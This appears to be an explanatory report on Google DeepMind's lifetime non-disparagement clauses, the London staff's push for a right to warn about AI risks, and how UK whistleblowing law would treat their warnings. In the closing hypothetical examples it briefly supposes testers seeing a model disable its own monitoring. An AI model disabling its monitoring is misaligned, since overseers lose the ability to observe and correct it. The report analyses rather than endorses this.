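# Google DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clauses and its London staff's demand for a right to warn about AI risks

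## What happened at Google DeepMind, and the background

Google DeepMind, based in London, is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. In November 2026 a dispute between the laboratory and some of its London staff became public. The staff want to be free to warn people outside the company about the risks of AI. Some of them have signed employment contracts that permanently forbid them to criticise Google, even after they leave. Google says that it does not enforce the ban against former employees, and it has changed the contracts it offers to new employees. The staff want Google to remove the ban from existing contracts too.

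The Washington Post broke the story on 3 November. Before then, a former engineer, Sofia Liguori, had criticised Google in a BBC interview despite a ban on doing so in her contract, which led her former colleagues to check what they had signed. Liguori had resigned over Google's military work, especially an April 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

### A London laboratory inside Google

DeepMind started as an independent company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led the new unit, said in the launch announcement that the reasons for the merger included speed and simpler decision-making.

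Another reorganisation followed in August 2026. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the laboratory and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of what Hassabis called "the AI engine room of Google" and now reports to Pichai. His job covers the Gemini models (Google's general-purpose AI systems), frontier research and the Gemini app, which then had more than 950 million monthly users.

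Some DeepMind employees thought the reshuffle further weakened a once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google also decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described worries that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

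Around 1,000 staff are tied to the London office, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). They work under UK employment contracts, so their dispute with a Californian company depends largely on British law.

### Criticism, secrets and warnings

Press coverage of the dispute often confuses two kinds of contract term. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A confidentiality clause, which many people call an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), forbids a person from revealing non-public information.

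Suppose an engineer leaves Google and tells a newspaper that the company was wrong to sell AI to the Pentagon. A confidentiality clause would not cover the remark, because the sale is public knowledge, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid it as criticism. If the engineer instead told a friend at a rival firm how impressively an unreleased Gemini model performed in tests, that would breach a confidentiality clause but not a non-disparagement clause.

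The dispute is over a non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls it a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), as does some coverage abroad. This confusion makes the staff's demand look larger than it is. An AI company has clear reasons to keep model designs and security arrangements secret, and removing a ban on criticism would not change any duty of confidentiality.

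Staff and campaigners often speak of a right to warn, meaning the freedom of current and former AI company staff to raise concerns about risk outside the company, including in public, without retaliation. This requires more than removing a non-disparagement clause, because a researcher whose contract permits criticism may still lose their job for voicing it, and a warning about a specific danger may depend on facts that the company treats as confidential.

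### The Pentagon contract and the letter against it

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified military networks. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", so the limit is what the law permits rather than what Google would approve. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the permitted uses. Critics told Nolan that the deal could open the way to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, with few enforceable limits.

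Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the deal, makes the same complaint. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that the contract does not restrict either use and that its terms are weaker than those OpenAI obtained. Turner had argued unsuccessfully for an alternative he had drafted, so this is the reading of a participant in the dispute.

Nolan reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted contracts similar to Google's. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

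More than 600 Google employees, including Liguori, signed an open letter to Pichai against the deal, but Google went ahead. In 2018, by contrast, thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several people resigned, and Google gave up the contract. The company then published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that commitment from its website in February 2025. DeepMind's older staff may have a further grievance. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* states that Hassabis sold the company to Google on condition that nothing like the Pentagon arrangement would happen.

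The 2026 letter achieved little, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the leverage of Google's staff now appears limited. Current and former employees said that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the technology industry had weakened their bargaining position. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the leverage had never been very direct. Staff pointed out a problem, the researcher said, and so made a controversial project more troublesome until the company no longer found it worthwhile.

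If that is right, the non-disparagement clause matters much more than its place in the small print suggests. Public criticism is one of the main ways staff can raise that cost, and people who have resigned are the obvious ones to voice it, since Google can no longer dismiss them. The clause still binds them after they leave.

Staff who protested inside the company also had reason to be cautious. In May 2026, when London staff also asked Google to recognise two unions, a former DeepMind engineer brought a legal claim for unlawful dismissal. The engineer had used internal forums, email and flyers to question Google's supply of cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). Foxglove is a British campaign group that supports the engineer, and its account gives one side of the case. Whether or not that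 account is accurate, the claim probably discouraged colleagues who were considering speaking up.

### Sofia Liguori resigns and speaks

Liguori, an Italian living in London, joined DeepMind in May 2023 with a background in theoretical physics. She belonged to a team that looks for socially useful applications of AI, and her own project studied how power flows through electricity grids, to save energy and cut carbon emissions. Her work had nothing to do with weapons, but she has since called it the "nice face of the devil".

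Her objections began with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing to the Israeli state since 2021. She did not know about it when she joined. During maternity leave she followed the war in Gaza and came to believe that her employer was complicit in what she calls a genocide. Google has denied that its work for Israel is aimed at secret or especially sensitive military uses, such as weapons or intelligence work. Breese disputes this, citing training materials leaked in 2022 that showed Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

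After returning to work in August 2025, Liguori tried to raise her concerns internally. She wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. Google says that employees have internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility. Liguori's experience explains why she stopped expecting much from those channels, though it is only one person's and concerned a political question more than a technical hazard.

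The Pentagon contract was her final reason for leaving. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she used sick leave and holiday to avoid working for the company from the day after Google announced the contract. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026.

Biddle distinguishes her from the AI researchers who have quit over fears that AI might one day turn against humanity, because she resigned over what Google was already doing. But her farewell letter, which urged colleagues to "stay human", also said that she no longer expected the technology to have a net positive effect on society, and that the race to deploy agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) was a terrible idea at this moment in history. She has also argued that the greatest danger may come from AI that works exactly as its makers intend, when they have agreed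 not to restrict or monitor how customers use it.

Liguori's contract forbade all of this criticism of Google. She had long accepted that her activism might get her dismissed, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". A lawsuit would have set a private individual against a company worth trillions of dollars. She went ahead regardless, and *The Intercept* published her interview with Biddle on 21 October. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), she said in her BBC interview that she had decided to disregard the restriction, which in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. In ETTE Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she encouraged others to do the same and distinguished the boundaries that employees perceive from the real ones.

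### Her colleagues read their contracts

The clause drew attention almost at once. On 21 October the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch congratulated Liguori on X and added that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and AI in warfare because of their contracts. Some of her former colleagues checked their own paperwork, and many found the same restriction, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026), a Brazilian account of the Post's story. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) traces these checks to two resignations over military work that month, while most other accounts mention only Liguori's.

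Dozens of employees then joined a discussion of the clause on an internal platform. Some criticised it openly, and some posted emojis that alluded to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that many of them had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job. This may help explain why it came as a surprise, since someone about to join a laboratory with DeepMind's reputation has little reason to study a term about criticising it and little power to refuse.

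The Post's report of 3 November made the discussion public. By then a Google executive had told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and a spokesperson confirmed that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond the end of employment. Neither step changed the contracts of people already at the company, and the staff have asked their managers to take the wording out of those contracts. They argue that an executive's assurance leaves them unsure of what they may say in public, as International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports.

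The staff have been clearer about wanting the clauses removed than about what they want to say. Military contracts set off the dispute, through Liguori, but the employees who spoke to the Post described much broader concerns. One called the technology "really consequential" and said that public statements by staff are often the only way people learn of harms and potential harms. Another, in Jornal 24 Horas's version, spoke of AI's enormous potential impact on humanity and democracy, and neither is quoted as mentioning the Pentagon.

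A non-disparagement clause covers any remark that reflects badly on Google, whether it is an objection to an arms contract, a worry about losing control of AI systems or a complaint about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to children. People with separate concerns therefore have a common interest in removing it, so support for the demand is weak evidence of how many DeepMind staff share Liguori's view of Gaza, or anyone else's view of the risks from advanced AI.

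The timing probably helped. The A.V. Club notes that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned in the preceding months over their companies' handling of AI risks, and people at those two companies had led public calls to slow AI development. Few people from Google had joined those calls. The evidence does not show that the clause caused Google's relative silence, since Google's researchers may simply disagree with the calls or prefer to argue internally. AI risk was not a taboo subject at the company. DeepMind's chief had warned in October of serious incidents involving AI agents, according to Jornal 24 Horas. A general warning like that does not criticise Google, but an employee who said that Google's own precautions were inadequate would be in a different position under the contract.

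### How much is known

The Post based its report on one employment contract, which its reporters reviewed, and on interviews with two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Most of the articles that followed in early November drew on the same material, so they add little evidence. For instance, the claim that dozens of people joined the internal discussion comes from the two employees.

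The clause's existence is nonetheless well established. Liguori has described it under her own name, at some legal risk. Google has in effect confirmed it by removing the lifetime ban from its new contracts, which it could do only if earlier ones had contained it.

The largest gap is the number of people the clause binds, which Radar Digital states nobody has disclosed. Press accounts differ. International Business Times writes of "some" London-based employees, Wilkins says that many of those in the discussion had signed, and The A.V. Club writes as though the ban covered the whole laboratory. A change to the contracts of new hires in general suggests a standard term, which would probably bind a high share of the roughly 1,000 London staff. There is not even a rough estimate of how many other people signed the clause and have since left. The clause may also reach beyond DeepMind, because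 the Google executive addressed the company's UK staff and not the laboratory alone.

It is also unclear when Google first used the lifetime wording in its UK contracts, and whether employees in other countries have signed anything similar. Both points affect how much the new contracts achieve. If the wording is recent, ordinary turnover will fairly soon leave few current staff bound by it, but if Google used it for a decade, a large group of experienced researchers will remain bound for life.

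By 9 November, when ETTE Media published its interview with Liguori, Google had given its assurance to former staff and changed its terms for new hires, but the staff were still asking it to amend the older contracts. This still appears to be the case in early December 2026.

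## What the clause forbids and how it deters people from speaking

Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Liguori shared her employment contract when she resigned, and describes a clause that bars employees for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Steinhorn, Breese and the news sites that retold the Post's story all paraphrase the clause without quoting it, so some questions about its reach that depend on the exact wording remain open.

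### The terms, as far as they are known

Employees signed the clause when they were hired. A new recruit has no grievance yet, probably has no lawyer, and cannot know what the company will do later. When Liguori joined, Google still publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons. Google later dropped that promise, but the clause still barred her from criticising the company. By contrast, OpenAI's exit agreements, which caused a scandal in 2024, came at the end of a job, when people knew what they were agreeing not to say.

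Accounts differ on what the clause covers. Most say it forbids criticism of Google, while Steinhorn mentions only DeepMind. Radar Digital describes a ban on public criticism, but a ban on "sharing negative opinions" could also apply to a conversation with a friend. It is unclear whether the clause protects Google's executives and products as well as the company.

The reports mention no special penalty for breaking the clause, such as a fixed fine or the loss of shares. If there is none, the ordinary remedies apply. Google could discipline or dismiss a current employee without going to court, but it would have to sue a former one.

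Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other frontier AI laboratories and found none with a clause as restrictive as Google's. Her account is weak evidence that Google's terms are unusual, because she is a party to the dispute and other laboratories' contracts are mostly private.

### Why truth may be no defence

Most people who criticise a company risk only a defamation claim, and English law gives them several protections. They have a defence if they can prove that what they said was true. The law also protects honest opinions and many statements on matters of public interest. The company must also show that the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to.

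Defamation law imposes the same duty on everyone, but a claim for breach of contract rests on a promise that someone chose to make, and people can promise to keep quiet about something true. If an engineer promised never to criticise Google and then said accurately that it had released a model before finishing the safety tests, she would have broken her promise. Google would not need to show that her statement was false, only that the clause covered it.

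English judges have accepted that such promises can go further than defamation law. In 2013 the financier Sabby Mionis settled a libel claim against a Greek-language newspaper, which promised, among other things, not to publish anything that referred to him or his immediate family. When he later went to court to enforce the promise, the first judge, Sir David Eady, refused an injunction but saw nothing wrong in principle with such a broad term. Eady said, in remarks quoted by Press Gazette, that people settling a lawsuit may agree to terms "wider than the scope of legal remedies obtainable from the court".

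Liguori answers that "Criticism is not disparagement", which could also be a legal argument. If the contract uses the word "disparage" without defining it, a court would have to decide what it means. She could then argue that it covers only unfair or untrue attacks, which would make the truth of a statement relevant. The argument would be much weaker if the contract expressly forbids criticism or negative opinions, as the press accounts suggest.

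### What Google would have to prove

If Google sued a former engineer over a newspaper interview, it would have to show that the clause covered what she said and still bound her. The clause might no longer bind her if Google had seriously broken the contract itself, for example by dismissing her without the notice it owed her. Since *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), English courts have generally released employees from restrictions on their later conduct in such cases.

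Google would find it difficult to win substantial damages. Damages in a contract case compensate for a loss rather than punish, so the company would need evidence that the interview had cost it money, such as a customer who cancelled an order because of it. But Google's military contracts have been in the news for years, and many of its own employees have openly opposed them, so it would be very hard to isolate the effect of one more critic. Without proof of loss, Google would probably receive only a token sum.

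An injunction is a more serious threat. It is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can fine or imprison a person who disobeys. English courts are usually willing to enforce a promise not to do something without proof of financial loss. Mionis eventually got his injunction. Eady had thought the newspaper's promise too vague to enforce, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2017, as Inforrm's *Case Law Mionis v Democratic Press SA* (2017) explains. The court also sent the case back to the High Court for an inquiry into damages.

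Google would want an injunction before the interview appeared, but that is harder to get. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a court may not stop a publication before trial unless it is satisfied that the claimant is likely to win.

Claimants sometimes pass this test. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped *The Telegraph* from publishing allegations of misconduct against a senior executive, later named as Sir Philip Green. Five employees had complained about him and then signed NDAs as part of settlements, according to PILA's *UK Court of Appeal grants interim injunction on foot of non-disclosure agreements* (2018). The order applied to the newspaper even though it had not signed an NDA. But that case concerned confidential information. A newspaper that prints a former engineer's opinion of a well-known contract reveals no secret, so Google would have a weaker case for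 stopping it.

### The engineer's defences

The engineer could argue that the clause is a restraint of trade. English courts enforce a term that limits a person's freedom to work only if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than is reasonable. The usual example is a ban on joining a competitor, which courts often accept for a few months. A lifetime restriction would be extremely hard to justify under this test.

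Google could reply that the test does not apply, because the clause leaves former employees free to take any job. This reply is less convincing for AI researchers than for most workers, because someone who leaves DeepMind for a university, or for an organisation that tests AI models, may have to publish unfavourable findings about Gemini as part of the job. This objection to Google's reply would be much weaker for an engineer who left to teach mathematics.

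She could also appeal to public policy. Courts will not enforce an agreement to hide a crime, for example. Separately, a statute voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets the tests of the Employment Rights Act 1996. But a lot of criticism exposes no such wrongdoing. People can object on moral and political grounds to an AI company working for armies, even when the contract is lawful.

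Her remaining defence is freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Although Google is a private company, English courts have to respect this right when they decide what to enforce. But Article 10, as set out in *BHAM v Reuters Ltd*, allows restrictions that are necessary to protect "the reputation or rights of others", and those rights can include rights under a contract.

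The newspaper in the Mionis case relied on both of these last defences, arguing that the terms were too wide and that enforcing them would be disproportionate and contrary to public policy, according to Asian Express. The newspaper lost. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court of Appeal recognised the importance of press freedom and said that any restriction must be proportionate, but held that protecting the parties' rights under a valid settlement was a permitted reason for restricting it.

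This is a bad precedent for Google's staff, but their circumstances are very different. Mionis and the newspaper were ending a lawsuit, and he gave up a libel claim in return for the promise. In the *Telegraph* case, the court gave weight to the employees having signed freely, with independent legal advice, and having received substantial payments, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *ABC & Ors v Telegraph Media Group*. A recruit at DeepMind had no dispute to settle, and she received a job in return for signing, but probably no legal advice or separate payment for her silence.

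Google would therefore probably struggle to get an injunction against a former employee who criticised its approach to AI risk. Judges tend to strongly protect speech on matters of public concern, and a promise signed as routine paperwork is a poor reason to override that protection. But neither of these cases involved a lifetime ban signed on hiring, so a DeepMind engineer could not be certain of winning.

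### How a doubtful clause still deters

Someone who would probably win in court may still decide not to speak. In the English civil courts, the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs as well as their own, and even the winner rarely recovers all of their costs.

Suppose that losing to Google would cost an engineer £200,000, and that she puts the chance of Google suing her and winning at 2%. Her expected loss is £4,000, and she might think an important warning worth that much. But she cannot average the risk over many lawsuits, as a large company can. She faces a 2% chance of financial ruin and a larger chance of a stressful lawsuit that she eventually wins, while almost all the benefits of her warning go to other people.

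Unlike an employee, Google could easily afford the legal fees, since Breese puts its parent company's market value at around $3.5 trillion. Google does have reasons not to sue, because a trial would draw attention to the criticism and might force the company to hand over embarrassing internal documents. But an employee cannot be sure that these reasons will always prevail, especially when the clause lasts for life and Google's managers and policies may change.

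Uncertainty about what the clause covers also deters people from speaking. An engineer might wonder whether she may say that a rival's model is safer, sign an open letter about the whole industry, or give a frank answer at a conference. She has to decide without knowing how a court would rule. A cautious person will avoid anything that might count as criticism, so the clause probably suppresses more speech than it forbids.

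Wilkins quotes a DeepMind employee who told the Post that even if the clause is not enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". The employee is guessing at Google's motives, and the company's lawyers may have copied a standard term without much thought. Either way, the effect on a worried employee is similar.

The clause probably deters people with mild concerns more than people with strong ones. Liguori felt strongly enough about Google's military work to accept the risk of a lawsuit. A colleague who only thought that a team had rushed one set of safety tests would have much less reason to take that risk. So the public may hear from the angriest former employees and miss the moderate ones, whose warnings would often be more specific and useful, and this is arguably bad for Google too.

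### Meta's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Press accounts mention no case in which Google has sued anyone under its clause. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has enforced a similar one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the company's director of global public policy until 2017, signed a non-disparagement clause to receive severance pay. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. She alleged that senior executives had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to try to gain access to China, and that the company had mishandled her complaints of sexual harassment. Meta says the book is false.

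Within days, Meta sought an emergency order to stop Wynn-Williams from promoting the book (Passantino, 2026, *Meta's Speech Muzzle*). An arbitrator, a private judge who decides disputes under a contract, granted it. The order did not stop the publisher from selling the book, which became a bestseller. But Meta threatened Wynn-Williams with damages of $50,000 for each time she repeated her claims in public, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*. Blueprint, which gave her a whistleblowing prize in 2025, says the dispute drove her close to bankruptcy.

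She has also struggled to work out what the order allows. In a sworn declaration, she said Meta had interpreted it to cover even private conversations with her family at home. On 31 May 2026 she joined a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, and sat on stage for an hour without speaking, to avoid any accusation of a breach. Meta still asked the arbitrator for further sanctions. She says company officials attended her events and kept photographs and written records of her movements.

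In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California, asking it to throw out the order and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. She argues that the order violates her First Amendment right to free speech. This may be difficult to establish, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. She also says that she signed under financial pressure. Meta replies that she accepted a large payment and that the arbitrator has already ruled that her book broke the agreement. *A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) treats the case as a test of whether the rules on non-disclosure adopted after the #MeToo movement still have force.

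Google would have a harder time doing the same in London. Meta paid Wynn-Williams when she left in return for promises that included her silence, so its claim looks more like enforcing a fair exchange. Meta also had a private arbitrator who could act within days. No account of the DeepMind contracts mentions arbitration, so Google would probably have to persuade a judge under the stricter test in the Human Rights Act. The accounts also don't mention a fixed sum for each breach, and an English court would refuse to enforce one that was out of all proportion to Google's legitimate interests.

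Even so, the case makes the threat more believable. A DeepMind engineer considering speaking out can see that a large technology company was willing to pursue a former employee for more than a year over a clause she had signed long before. Wynn-Williams says Meta meant to intimidate other potential whistleblowers, and its action could easily have that effect whatever Meta intended.

### Research on whether such contracts silence workers

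The evidence from DeepMind itself is anecdotal. A few people say that they or their colleagues are afraid to speak, but nobody can count the warnings that people withheld. Economists have tried to address this problem by studying what happens when the law weakens such contracts.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, examines laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct such as sexual harassment. After the laws took effect, employers' ratings fell on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their companies, and more reviews mentioned harassment. Workers who left negative reviews also became less likely to hide details such as their job title. This suggests that the agreements had been suppressing criticism, even on a site where workers could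 post anonymously.

The study is good evidence that contracts can silence workers, but weaker evidence of how strongly Google's clause does so. It covered confidentiality agreements rather than bans on criticism, and mostly ordinary complaints about working conditions. A ban on criticism might deter more speech, because it covers opinions as well as facts. But AI researchers are well paid and in demand, so they may fear their employers less than most workers do.

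Research on non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival firm, suggests that a contract term can affect behavior even when it is unenforceable. Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Some states, including California, do not enforce non-competes. Workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor even in those states, and they often gave the clause as a reason for turning down an offer.

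The survey cannot fully rule out other differences between workers who sign such clauses and those who do not. But it found that workers who expected a lawsuit were more likely to cite the clause as a reason for staying. If the same is true at DeepMind, whether staff expect Google to sue may matter more than whether an English court would enforce the clause.

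## Which warnings UK law protects despite the contract

A contract cannot stop a worker in Britain from making a protected disclosure. Parliament created this protection in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) traces the reform to scandals and disasters of the 1980s and 1990s, in which many staff had known of serious problems but kept quiet for fear of the consequences. Whether the law protects a DeepMind engineer's warning depends on what she discloses and to whom, and it does not cover much of what AI researchers say in public.

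### The test in section 43B

Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 sets out the main test, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal restated in *Mr. O. E. Olarewaju v Bupa Care Services Ltd* (2026). The worker must disclose information, and she must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show at least one failure on a fixed list.

Information means facts, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained in *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010). Saying that nobody has cleaned a hospital's wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday gives information, while saying only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules makes an allegation. The Court of Appeal relaxed this distinction in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), holding that an allegation can also contain information and that the setting can supply missing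 facts, for instance if a nurse points at the needles while she complains. The statement must still be specific enough that it could show a listed failure.

The public interest requirement is rarely an obstacle for a warning about AI safety. The wrongdoing generally has to affect people other than the worker, according to the UK government's *Employment Rights Act 2025* factsheet, and a tribunal may also consider how serious it is and who is responsible. In *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that an estate agent could reasonably believe it was in the public interest to expose alleged false accounting that reduced the commission of about 100 managers. A warning about a danger to Gemini's users would have a much stronger claim to be in the public interest.

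The worker's motives do not have to be pure either. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's*, a tribunal rejected a claim partly because it thought the disclosure was not in the public interest and the claimant had not proved any of the listed failures. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was wrong in law because the test concerns what the worker believed. The Solicitors Journal's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited* explains that even a disclosure driven entirely by a personal grievance may qualify if the worker genuinely considered the public interest. So Google could not defeat an engineer's claim over a safety warning merely by showing that the engineer was angry about Gaza or a missed promotion.

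The listed failures are:

- a criminal offence
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to anyone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, since April 2026
- the deliberate concealment of any of these

Most of the list covers past, present and likely future failures. The person responsible does not have to be the employer, so an engineer at Google could report a crime by one of its customers.

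A worker's warning can be protected even if she is wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a lecturer had reported a colleague for what he believed was the crime of inciting racial hatred. The colleague's alleged remarks concerned religion, and inciting religious hatred was not yet a crime. The Court of Appeal held that a reasonable but mistaken belief was enough. Tribunals judge reasonableness from the position of someone like the claimant, so they may respect an AI researcher's reading of a test result, but they will also expect her to notice weaknesses that a layperson would miss.

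### What section 43J removes from the clause

Section 43J of the same Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This covers bans on criticism as well as duties of confidentiality, and it applies to settlement agreements and to the contracts that DeepMind's current and former staff have already signed.

Section 43J voids the clause only "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the clause still applies, subject to the general defences to a contract claim. If an engineer made a protected disclosure about a dangerous model and, in the same interview, called Google's leadership greedy, Google could not use the clause against the disclosure, but section 43J would not protect the insult.

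The Court of Appeal considered the section in *Daniel Rogerson v Erhard-Jensen Ontological/Phenomenological Initiative Limited* (2025). Rogerson had worked in Werner Erhard's London home. After resigning in 2019, he alleged that Erhard had regularly abused staff, verbally and physically, which Erhard's side denies. Rogerson had signed a confidentiality agreement with a charity registered in Singapore. The charity began arbitration against him there, seeking £50,000 in damages and an order to keep him away from past and present staff.

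Lady Justice Andrews said section 43J would have prevented the charity from using the agreement against a protected disclosure in a British court. She added that British courts would not enforce a Singapore award that did so, even if Singapore law governed the agreement. An employer therefore cannot avoid section 43J by choosing foreign law and a private arbitrator. She accepted that a confidentiality clause might remain enforceable for other information, such as trade secrets. The Supreme Court later refused permission to appeal, according to 11KBW's *Rita Dias and Paddy Halliday discuss judicial proceedings immunity*, so the ruling stands.

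The remark about trade secrets matters at an AI company because evidence of danger is often mixed with valuable technical details. An engineer might need to reveal that a model gave useful help with a weapon, but she would rarely need to reveal how Google trained it. If she also published the training method, Google could argue that this part of her disclosure showed no failure and broke her duty of confidentiality.

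Under section 43J, an employee must still decide whether to speak before any tribunal has decided whether her disclosure is protected. Some employers reduce this uncertainty by stating in the contract that nothing in it prevents a protected disclosure. It is unclear whether DeepMind's contracts include such a statement. The statement makes little legal difference, but without it, an employee who reads a lifetime ban could easily believe that the ban has no exceptions.

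### People who have left

Much of the DeepMind dispute concerns what people may say after they resign. The leading case on former employees is *Woodward v Abbey National Plc* (2006). Diana Woodward was head of financial institutions at the bank until it made her redundant in 1994. According to the trade union law firm Thompsons, she claimed that the bank later withheld references and failed to help her find other work because she had exposed dubious financial practices while she worked there. The tribunal thought an earlier ruling prevented it from hearing a complaint about events after she left.

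The Court of Appeal let her claim proceed. Lord Justice Ward said it "simply makes no sense at all" to protect current employees and not former ones (Thomas, 2006, *Personnel Today*). He pointed out that an embittered employer may dismiss the whistleblower and then keep making their life difficult.

Woodward and the doctor in *Day v Lewisham & Greenwich NHS Trust*, a 2025 case described in 5 Essex Chambers' *Whistleblowing detriments can still bite after the employment has terminated* (2025), had both blown the whistle while still employed. The law also appears to protect a DeepMind researcher who gives her first warning after resigning. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a disclosure made after the job has ended can qualify for protection. Rogerson also made his allegations after resigning. The Court of Appeal only assumed for the purposes of the appeal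 that the allegations were protected, but both sides accepted that he counted as a worker.

The law protects former employees only against harm closely connected to the employment relationship (Bell, Meyer and Larter, *Whistleblowing*, 2025). A lawsuit by Google over a clause in an employment contract would almost certainly meet that condition.

### Failures abroad and official secrets

Under section 43B(2), it does not matter whether the failure happens in the UK or whether British law applies to it. This largely removes the difficulty that Google trains and sells its models across the world and that its military customers operate far from London.

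British law does not appear to contain a specific duty to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities before release. California and the European Union, however, require developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks, among other duties. A London engineer who reasonably believed that Google was breaking one of those laws could rely on that law in a British tribunal.

State secrets are a bigger obstacle. Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to the British government's contractors as well as its officials. If an engineer on a British defence project gave a newspaper damaging information about it without permission, she could commit an offence under that Act, which has no public interest defence. If she did, she would also lose her whistleblower protection, however serious the wrongdoing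 she exposed.

The law is less settled for the Pentagon contract, because the 1989 Act mainly protects British secrets and section 43B(3) does not specify whether an offence under foreign law counts. A tribunal might decide that only British crimes count, since the previous subsection expressly mentions foreign law and this one does not. That reading would protect an engineer against Google but not against American prosecutors. The United States charged Julian Assange, an Australian, under its Espionage Act for obtaining and publishing secrets while he was outside the country.

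Few of DeepMind's London staff are likely to see classified American material. They can discuss what newspapers have already reported about the contract without revealing a secret, so the criminal exclusion would seldom apply to them. Their more common difficulty is not having enough facts.

### Three warnings put through the test

Suppose an engineer reports: "In March our model gave testers working instructions for making a nerve agent. The company knew, and released it in April without fixing the problem." Her report gives information about specific, dated events, and the public interest is obvious. Because the company has already released the model, she can argue that it is endangering people now, without having to predict a future danger.

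Her warning would probably qualify. Google's best reply would be that her belief was unreasonable, perhaps because she knew the company had added a filter that blocked the instructions. That reply would be stronger if she had reported only that the model "failed a dangerous-capability test", without describing what it did. AI developers often set their alarm thresholds well below the level at which they expect real harm, so a failed test may show only that a model needs closer study.

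She might also rely on a breach of a legal obligation. A company's safety policy is usually just a promise to the public, and breaking it is not necessarily unlawful. But if a foreign statute requires the company to follow its published policy, as California's does for large developers, releasing the model could breach it. If Google had told a regulator that the model passed, she could also allege deliberate concealment.

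The law does not protect a warning that says only "The race to build powerful AI is reckless", because it is an opinion with no facts behind it. This is true however sincerely the employee holds it and however many experts agree. Much of Liguori's farewell letter would probably be unprotected for the same reason.

The engineer's statement that the race is reckless could qualify for protection if she added facts that she reasonably believed showed a danger to people. She might say that managers cut a model's testing from six weeks to one, and that testers had already seen it disable its own monitoring. But people with general views about the direction of AI often have no particular incident to report, so the non-disparagement clause restricts them most.

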